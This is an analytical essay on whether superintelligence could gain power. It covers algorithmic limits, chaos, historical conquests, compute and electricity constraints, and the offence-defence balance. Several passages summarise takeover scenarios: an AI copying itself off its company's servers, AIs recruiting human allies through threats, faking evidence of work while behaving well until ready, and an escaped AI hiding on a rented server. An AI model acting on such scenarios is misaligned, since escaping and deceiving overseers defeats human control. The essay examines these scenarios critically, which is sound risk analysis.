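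The other result is a limit on the *simplex method*, a textbook method for linear programming. The constraints in a linear programming problem describe a many-sided shape, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, there is always a reasonably short path. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls organising an unsuccessful online collaboration in 2010 to settle the question. OpenAI's AI found shapes on which even the shortest path is too long, so the simplex method can't always be efficient.

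This limit hardly matters in practice. According to Huiberts, the smallest such shape has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real programs also don't follow the textbook method exactly. Many shift the constraints very slightly before they start, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that versions of the method that do this are efficient. This is an example of Branwen's point about changing the problem, and here both the limit and the efficiency of the modified versions have been proved.

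The biggest surprise was probably OpenAI's disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis* in October. The hypothesis was that for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, the worst cases take at least cⁿ steps for some fixed c above 1, where n is the number of variables. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. The disproof means that for any c above 1, however close to 1, some method needs fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that this doesn't make P equal to NP. The number of steps can still grow faster than any fixed power of n, and the method may not help with problems of realistic size.

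Yampolskiy argued in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that if P and NP differ, better solutions to the hardest problems will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The 2026 results suggest that he was too pessimistic about intelligence, since better algorithms can greatly reduce the work on a hard problem without making it easy.

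The new algorithms are weaker evidence about practical power. Buterin points out that most of them are "galactic", which means they are faster than existing ones only for problems far larger than anyone will ever have. Later work may improve on these early discoveries, or practical methods may already have been fairly good. Either way, an expert's belief that something is impossible now seems a poor reason to think an AI can't do it. A proof is a much better reason, provided it covers the problem the AI needs to solve.

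### No free lunch

People sometimes cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s as an argument against the whole idea of superintelligence. It shows that a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. Suppose a program sees the digits 1, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, the next digit is 1 exactly half the time, so no rule for guessing beats any other.

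The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds on these "no free lunch" theorems in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment, surviving heat better than the bacteria in deep-sea vents and hunting better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but evolution couldn't produce it, because an adaptation to one environment is usually a handicap in another. He expects that specialist minds, too, will always beat a generalist at their own speciality.

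The standard reply is that the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of these are pure noise. The real world has regularities, so after a thousand sunrises, a program that expects another will do better than one that doesn't. It loses only in worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Hoel acknowledges this and relies on a looser principle about trade-offs instead.

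One of his readers gave a good answer to the looser version, pointing out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so trade-offs don't prevent one mind from being much more capable than another. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a system is close to the best possible design, and nobody has shown that humans are. The reader compared this to speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can travel far faster than people without getting anywhere near that limit.

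In his original 2017 article, Hoel thought no single network could both play perfect Go and tell a funny story. He later added that individual systems had become good at many tasks, and that he expected AI with human-level general ability in his lifetime. An AI agent can also get around the trade-off by running specialized programs, such as Stockfish for chess, instead of being good at every task itself.

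### Why the weather stays unpredictable

Chaos limits what an AI can know even if its computer is perfect. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by ε and the error grows at a rate λ, it reaches the size Δ, where the forecast becomes useless, after

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

The forecast horizon T grows only with the logarithm of the precision. To see how slow that is, suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8°C:

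| Error in the first measurement | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 8 days |
| 0.05°C | 15 days |
| 0.005°C | 21 days |
| 0.0000005°C | 48 days |

Instruments a million times as precise would extend the forecast from eight days to 48. A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the model and get more out of the existing data, but that would only bring the forecast closer to the predictability horizon.

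Even this table is too optimistic for the real atmosphere. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can't extend the forecast horizon indefinitely. Small weather patterns change faster than large ones, so an error in measuring a gust of wind spreads to the forecast for the surrounding cloud within minutes, then to the storm within hours and the whole region within days.

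Suppose it takes five days for errors at a scale of 500 kilometres to spoil the forecast at 1,000 kilometres. In a standard model of turbulence, each step down to half the size takes 0.63 times as long as the one before. If observers measure everything down to some very small scale, the total is at most

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 13.5 days

The same kind of sum produced a singularity in the growth models, where infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. Here, infinitely many improvements in measurement extend the forecast by only a finite time. Measuring all movements of the air down to about one kilometre across gives nearly all of the 13.5 days, and measuring every smaller movement adds only about three hours. Researchers still disagree about the true horizon for the atmosphere, but most estimates are around two or three weeks.

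An AI might not need a forecast if it could control the system instead. Branwen quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Some fighter aircraft are deliberately unstable and stay in the air because a computer corrects them many times a second. The computer doesn't have to predict what the air will do in an hour, but it relies on sensors and control surfaces exactly where it needs them. Nobody has anything similar for the atmosphere, a stock market or an election.

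Chaos also doesn't prevent forecasts of averages. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but January will certainly be colder than July. An AI making a long, complicated plan would therefore do best to choose one that works in most of the ways events could turn out. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a precise chain of events over months or years.

### Missing information and lost games

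Sometimes the data doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a spy shifts each letter of a five-letter message by its own random amount, then destroys the only copies of the key. The encrypted text fits "march", "stand" and every other combination of five letters equally well. An infinitely fast computer could list all 11.9 million possibilities but would have no way to choose between them. With an ordinary cipher, a computer that tried every key would usually recognise the right one because it produced readable text.

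Few real questions are this hopeless, because most events leave several traces. An AI might work out a company's secret plans from its job advertisements and equipment orders. But each yes-or-no answer can at most halve the remaining possibilities, so finding the right one among a million equally likely explanations takes about 20 answers, however intelligent the AI is. If the existing data doesn't contain those answers, the AI has to run an experiment and wait for the result.

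Other problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. So an AI can't have a method that predicts what every possible successor will do. It may still be able to prove useful things about a particular successor, especially one it designs to make such proofs easier.

More intelligence also doesn't help a player who already plays a game perfectly. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007. The game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a perfect opponent.

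In some games, one player is bound to lose if the opponent plays correctly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always leave a multiple of four (16, 12, 8, 4 and finally none), so a superintelligence that goes first will lose to anyone who uses this strategy.

But the ten-year-old has to know the trick. In complicated games nobody plays perfectly, and a stronger player often wins from a position that is theoretically lost. The chess program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of its knights, though it would almost certainly lose from that position against a perfect opponent. A new AI without money, factories or soldiers of its own would start with a much larger handicap, and whether it could recover would depend partly on how well people used their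 advantage.

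## Whether intelligence turns into resources and power

The chess engine Leela can win after giving up a knight because it still has its other pieces. A new AI would have no legal rights or body, and it would run on someone else's computers. According to step 4 of the singularity argument, a sufficiently intelligent system could still get whatever it lacked by earning it, persuading people to hand it over, inventing a substitute or taking it.

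### One very capable system

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the boldest version of this claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can predict the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence without predicting its moves, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to the chess engine Stockfish without knowing how. They also compare us to the Aztecs, who had no way to guess what a gun could do when they saw the first Spanish ships arrive. A superintelligence might likewise win by using facts that nobody has discovered yet.

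It could start in more ordinary ways. In the book's main scenario, an AI called Sable copies itself off its company's computers, gets money and has people do physical work for it.

People sometimes give money to machines. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes and requests for funds on X. Its holdings later became worth millions because of a cryptocurrency that its fans promoted. The case shows that an AI can attract resources, but it doesn't show that an AI can keep them, because the chatbot's creator ran the account and controlled the money.

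The comparison with Stockfish assumes that both sides start with equal forces, which an AI and humanity wouldn't.

### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AIs work together to overthrow humanity and leaves aside why they would.

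Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so Karnofsky argues that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists and traders, and use it to buy more hardware. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

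Karnofsky thinks the AIs would prepare for people trying to switch off their servers by setting up a "headquarters" that couldn't easily be shut down. They could use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers in their own names. Or they could secretly use a company's servers while faking the evidence that they were doing their jobs. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are bound to fail.

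Another objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That is true, but he assumed from the start that they would. Copies of one model may well cooperate, since they have the same knowledge and probably the same aims. For the same reason, developers who catch one copy plotting learn something about the others. A plot that included models from competing companies would be harder to keep secret, because any of them might report it.

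### Cats, emus and a desert island

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made fun of the idea that intelligence brings power in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his site Idle Words. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have put an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have, but by using force rather than intelligence. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army's failed campaign against emus in the 1930s, when the birds scattered as soldiers attacked them with machine guns.

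In its point-by-point reply, MIRI argued that an AI doesn't need a body if it has an internet connection, because it can trade shares, rent computers and hire someone to catch the cat. People are also much easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, wages and blackmail. MIRI answered the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the side that adapts better, as when people who once fought rats with clubs turned to traps, poison and birth control.

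Later events in the campaign against the emus support MIRI's argument. In 1932 the soldiers fired nearly 10,000 rounds and, by their commander's count, killed just under 1,000 of about 20,000 birds. The government then left the job to hunters and paid them for each bird, and in six months of 1934 they claimed more than 57,000 bounties. The humans, who were the more intelligent side, failed at first and succeeded after they changed their method, though they also had many people with guns.

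Cegłowski's best argument is that much of what we call human intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. He points to the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, who can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. If Intel's best chip designers were on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before they could make chips again.

MIRI thought this was the wrong way round, because AIs are better than people at pooling what they know. It imagined a data centre with "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer in a rack), where anything one Einstein learns passes immediately to the rest. The example covers knowledge and teamwork but not tools. Intel's designers would be stuck on the island even if each knew everything Intel knows, because they wouldn't have its factories. The Einsteins would be better off only because they could contact people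 who do have factories, so their power would depend on what they could get those people to do.

### Are clever people powerful?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that intelligence outweighs other advantages, and found little. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't especially powerful. Among animals, elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule over them.

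Grace doubts the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to tell us much about superintelligence, because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, a large part of the whole range between random play and the champion. But a 2,000-point gap means odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of the better player, so her example also shows that skill can be overwhelming in a direct contest. Skill gives a much smaller advantage in a job, where a clever person mostly cooperates with others and shares the proceeds. Whether chess or employment is the better guide depends on whether an AI would compete with people or work for them.

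Grace also argues that we shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American benefits from everything people discovered in between. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century.

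This is a strong argument against a single AI of roughly human ability, but it hardly affects Karnofsky's, in which the AIs are numerous enough to form a society. Grace also thinks AIs are probably better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity has written down. She sees their position in society as the greater obstacle, because when an AI does valuable work, its owner gets the money, not the AI.

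In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that people get it from technology. Our brains are much like those of our distant ancestors, but technology lets us change the planet's climate. They see AI as another such technology, so they argue that an AI should be compared with people who also have AI.

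"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something close to the second prediction in 2025. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while either a chatbot or another person tried to influence their choices. The chatbot was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost people money. The sums were small and the human persuaders weren't professionals, so the study casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it.

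In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they say so little about self-improvement. They think many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs are obvious.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post for the AI Futures Project. He expects self-improvement within two to ten years to produce models so capable that these limits become irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it normal. A gradual start doesn't separate the two camps. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article for the magazine Asterisk, the *AI 2027* group also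 expects continuous progress, with a rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research.

A bank account illustrates their disagreement. Improving itself doesn't make an AI the account's legal owner, but it may make the AI better at breaking in or persuading the owner to make a payment. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power depends on permission as well as ability, and their view is convincing as long as people can refuse permission and enforce the refusal. That gets harder as companies let AI agents do more of their work.

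### Humans and other animals

Yudkowsky points out that humans took over the planet, but the timing suggests that intelligence alone wasn't enough. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago, when there were probably just a few million of them. For the 96% of our history before farming, humans had roughly modern brains but didn't dominate the world.

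Much of the difference came from people learning from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but much better at social tasks such as copying a solution.

Even intelligent adults can be helpless without what others have learned. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. The explorers had tried to live on nardoo, a local fern that is harmful unless it is prepared properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

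Intelligence combined with inherited knowledge can be very destructive. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300 and wiped out the moa, giant flightless birds, within about 150 years. The settlers probably numbered no more than a few thousand, but they brought dogs, fire and a long tradition of hunting.

AI would be closer to the settlers than to the first humans, because it learns from much of what people have written and each copy starts with what it learned. It doesn't need 300,000 years to build up a culture. It may still lack knowledge that people pass on by showing each other, such as how to fix a particular machine in a chip factory. Unlike the moa, people can also recognise a new threat and organise against it.

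### Small armies in the Americas

The Spanish conquests look more like a modern conflict, because both sides were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, so these cases can't show what intelligence alone achieves. They had steel, horses, guns and ships, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, he lost hundreds of men and might have lost the war if the city of Tlaxcala hadn't taken him in. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire just after a civil war there.

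Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that disease wasn't essential to such conquests. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, in a region where Europeans brought no new plague. This is a good reply, but the Portuguese held only ports there rather than empires. In tropical Africa, where disease killed Europeans instead, they mostly stayed near the coast until the 19th century.

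Looking only at famous victories also makes such conquests seem easier than they were. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same equipment as Cortés, and four of them survived.

These cases suggest that a small group can overthrow a state within a few years if it has better weapons, the state is already divided, and local people do most of the fighting. An AI might be very good at finding such divisions and recruiting allies, which is why human collaborators matter in Karnofsky's scenario. The cases give much less support to the idea that one clever newcomer could defeat a united opponent.

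### Could one system outgrow the world economy?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Hanson expected many AIs to grow along with the rest of the economy.

Hanson argued from earlier jumps in economic growth. Farming and industry made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world, because others traded with the innovators and copied them. Useful systems also contain many small improvements, more than any one team can make. A company that makes everything itself usually loses to one that specialises and buys the rest. An AI working alone would have to improve faster than everyone else who shares improvements to pull ahead of the whole economy.

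His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose research group in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The group developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but other companies made fortunes from these inventions.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the most important part of the loop, his researchers' brains, whereas an AI could improve the equivalent of its own brain. He also thought competing AIs might have such different designs that an improvement to one would be useless to another. They would then have little to trade or copy, just as human intelligence didn't spread to chimpanzees.

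Events since then have mostly favoured Hanson on copying. The leading companies all build their models in similar ways, and a successful method often reaches competitors within months. Copying may get harder, though, because AI companies publish less than they used to. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. One basic method now produces models that can program, translate and prove theorems, with far less specialised work for each skill than Hanson expected.

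A company that accounts for 0.1% of the world economy has to grow about a thousandfold relative to everyone else to match them, which takes ten doublings. If competitors can copy everything it does with a three-month delay, it has to fit all ten doublings into three months, doubling about every nine days.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Three months is close to the current gap between the best public models and the best *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out a month earlier, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

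Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Neither figure measures one company's lead over its closest rival. Rivals with closed models are probably closer than that, although, as Raschka notes, a company may have reached the same scores earlier with a private model.

At today's pace, a three-month lead gives only a small advantage. By METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so the leader's AI can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's. Software efficiency grows about threefold a year, so the leader also gets about 1.3 times as much out of the same chips.

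Now suppose progress becomes ten times as fast, as Chan and colleagues' model predicts after 17 months of full automation. The value of the lead then depends on when the rival speeds up:

| | Lead in progress at today's pace | Time horizon | Work from the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3 months | 1.8 times as long | 1.3 times as much |
| Ten times the pace, both speed up together | 3 months | 1.8 times as long | 1.3 times as much |
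| Ten times the pace, rival speeds up three months later | 30 months | 320 times as long | 16 times as much |

In the second row, the rival is only nine calendar days behind. This could happen if both companies learned the same methods at the same time, or if the rival could use the leader's public models for its own research. In the third row, the rival has to reach each stage by itself before it can speed up, and the gap becomes enormous.

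Even that lead might not be enough to dominate the world. Suppose the leader owns 10% of all AI chips and everyone else is three months behind. At today's pace, its better software gives it the equivalent of about 13% of the world's AI computing power. In the third row, it has about 63%, but it still has only a tenth of the chips and very few of the world's factories, power stations and soldiers. It would have about three months to secure a lasting advantage before its rivals reached the same level.

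### Chips, electricity and what already exists

Three months is a short time to build anything large. A new factory for advanced chips takes roughly two to four years, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Even at that rate, which is very fast for an industry, the computing power sold per quarter grows only about 26% in three months.

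Electricity for data centres grows even more slowly. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours, compared with about 485 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centres in 2025. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres' annual use would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing roughly 16% a year. The limits it named included delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

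More intelligence could ease some of these shortages, for example by getting more work out of each chip or finding spare capacity in the grid. But electrical transformers still have to be built from physical materials, and a company that orders one has to wait behind earlier orders.

People who expect AI to gain power quickly reply that it wouldn't have to build these things, because they already exist. In Karnofsky's scenario, people build the data centres and connect AI to factories, robots and weapons because it is profitable, and the AIs only have to take control at the end.

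An AI could also rent the chips it needed, possibly with stolen money. In February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 85,000 advanced AI chips for a year. Spending the money without attracting attention would be much harder, because few companies can supply that many chips and they would notice such a large order.

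An escaped AI would need far less just to survive. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of a single server with eight advanced chips. The AI could hide there quite easily, but it would have only a tiny fraction of its former company's computing power. To run millions of copies, it would need whole data centres, which are easy to find and cut off from the grid.

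Using existing resources also means depending on the people who maintain them. Chips fail, power stations need fuel and somebody has to repair the cables. An AI that wanted to do without people would first need robots that could do all this work, including making more robots. Until then, an AI that destroyed human society would also destroy its supply of electricity. An AI that didn't care about its survival, or one following orders from someone who wanted to cause as much harm as possible, wouldn't have this reason to wait.

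## Whether destruction is easier than creation

An AI that didn't care about its own survival would still have to succeed in destroying what people have built. Step 5 of the singularity argument treats this as the easy part, since destroying is easier than building and even a limited advantage should therefore be enough for a catastrophe. People who argue this way often run together four different claims:

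- There are more ways to break a thing than to build it.
- An attacker needs one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all.
- An attack can be faster than the repair.
- One side can destroy civilisation outright.

There are nearly always more ways to break a thing than to build it, but this has little to do with how hard it is to break or how long the damage lasts. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so almost any shuffle ruins the order it was sold in, yet anyone can restore that order in a few minutes. There are far more ways to make a useless bank vault out of steel than a working one, but that doesn't make a working vault easier to break into.

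The claim about weaknesses depends on how many of them an attacker has to get through. If a company's network has 1,000 weak points and its staff have a 99.9% chance of securing each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays open. But if an intruder also has to pass three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. An AI that could make a thousand separate attempts without anyone noticing would again have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The barriers therefore work much better if somebody is watching them.

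Attacks are often faster than repairs. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk within minutes, and staff needed ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The rebuilding would have taken far longer if one copy of a crucial database hadn't survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack.

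Anyone trying to destroy civilisation faces the same problem as Maersk's attackers, on a much larger scale. Unlike a thief, who needs only one open window, an attacker who wants to leave no survivors has to succeed everywhere, while the defenders need only one place to hold out. Suppose the world were 100 communities that could each carry on alone. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each one would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 90% chance for each, the chance of destroying them all would fall to about 1 in 38,000.

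That calculation assumes the attacks succeed or fail independently. They wouldn't if every community had the same weakness, such as identical software or vulnerability to the same disease. Civilisation could also collapse long before everyone was dead, if enough cities lost power and food at once. So the real communities are fewer and less independent than in the example, and the most worrying harms are those that spread by themselves or affect everyone in the same way.

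An AI that still depended on people and their factories would also harm itself by destroying them. Without people, most power stations that burn fuel would probably stop within days or weeks. If a tenth of the AI's chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years without factories to replace them. The AI would therefore have good reason to threaten destruction or cause a limited amount of it, but not to destroy everything it depended on.

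### Has the balance changed much in the past?

The *offence-defence balance* is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing or withstanding it. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each pair of opponents has a different balance for each goal. In one of its examples, an invader has to spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only the same amount to take all of it, because the small population can't guard the whole territory. How easily hackers steal data is therefore weak evidence of how easily anyone could end civilisation.

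The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware haven't taken over the internet. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, show no clear long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, Tabarrok explains this by arguing that defenders will spend more to neutralise a weapon that threatens greater losses. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective defence that costs less than the carrier.

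This works if the navy knows about the drones in time and somebody can build a defence at that price, but it is much less reassuring if the drones come as a surprise.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, argues that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Defenders had a strong advantage in the First World War, and the long stalemate killed millions. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, a share that no four groups came close to controlling 100,000 years ago. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the history of military technology supports the opposite of the usual view that an advantage for attackers makes war more likely. NDU Press (2021) finds that the balance on the battlefield constantly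 shifts.

O'Keefe's best point is that a temporary advantage can be enough. If an invader wipes out a people, it doesn't help them that the invader's weapons become obsolete a century later. War deaths have also swung roughly a hundredfold around their flat trend, and only people whose civilisation survived could have plotted that trend.

He adds that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter replied that this may only be because modern wars involve more of the planet. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly shows up in world figures. That seems a fair correction, though a war that reaches everywhere at once also leaves fewer places able to recover.

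Tabarrok's other explanation for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender. A country that invents a terrible weapon expects its rivals to copy it, so it starts work on a defence. O'Keefe doubts that this would hold for an AI that no longer needed human labour, since it could use a weapon that harms only living things and wouldn't have to protect itself.

### When both sides spend more

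Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, attackers often gain first and defenders later. While defences are thin, an attacker can concentrate on the gaps. Once defenders have enough resources to cover every gap, additional attackers have no easy targets.

In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which the French hadn't extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

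They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently and neither finds more than N, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) ÷ N

flaws that still work. Let N be 100, and let each side spend $1 million on searching while better tools make each flaw cheaper to find. The last two columns change one assumption each:

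| Cost of finding a flaw | Each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | If the attacker spends twice as much | If the defender fixes only half of what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| $40,000 | 25 | 19 | 38 | 22 |
| $20,000 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 38 |
| $12,500 | 80 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If an attacker and a defender have equal budgets, the attacker does best when each can find half the flaws in the software. Beyond that point, better tools help the defender, and when finding a flaw costs $10,000, even an attacker with twice the defender's budget gains nothing. Progress in AI could therefore make software more dangerous at first and safer later.

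Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats every flaw that the defender finds as fixed, so it doesn't include the last column. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the attacker's total never falls, however good the tools become.

The model has other simplifications. The defender does better if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws. But the model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, when programmers, and now AI, write new code every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the defender's later advantage also depends on organisations investing in defence.

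Missiles are an exception. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile. Then, on average, 10 missiles produce 5 hits and 1,000 produce 500, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To keep the average to about one hit, the defender needs three or four interceptors per missile against 10 missiles, but about ten per missile against 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the whole sky with interceptors in practice, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might do better.

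### Skill and organisation

The technology historian Rebecca Slayton disputes the common belief that cyberspace favours attackers. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she argues that attackers succeed mostly because their goals are simple and their victims manage their systems badly. Defenders have complete access to their own computers, and they can check software before releasing it and keep it up to date. An organisation that does these things well can make an attack expensive.

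Her main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it set back the nuclear programme by less than three months. The expensive part was learning how the centrifuges worked. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person, so an attacker may have to send spies to get it.

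A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier. One operation can't establish a general rule, but Stuxnet supports Slayton's narrower point that breaking into a computer is much easier than making the machine it controls fail in a particular way.

AI changes the costs in Slayton's analysis, because the main expense on both sides was the skilled labour of hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers. A company can now run AI agents that do some of this work cheaply, but agents can't as easily learn things that nobody has written down. Attacks on physical machinery should therefore stay harder than attacks on data, though Slayton warns that a determined enemy may be willing to pay for them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also questions whether attackers will have a lasting advantage, arguing that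 AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective.

### Finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

The best numbers come from software. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI.

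Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, that share now amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose 37%, while published flaws rose 105%. Attackers had used one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release.

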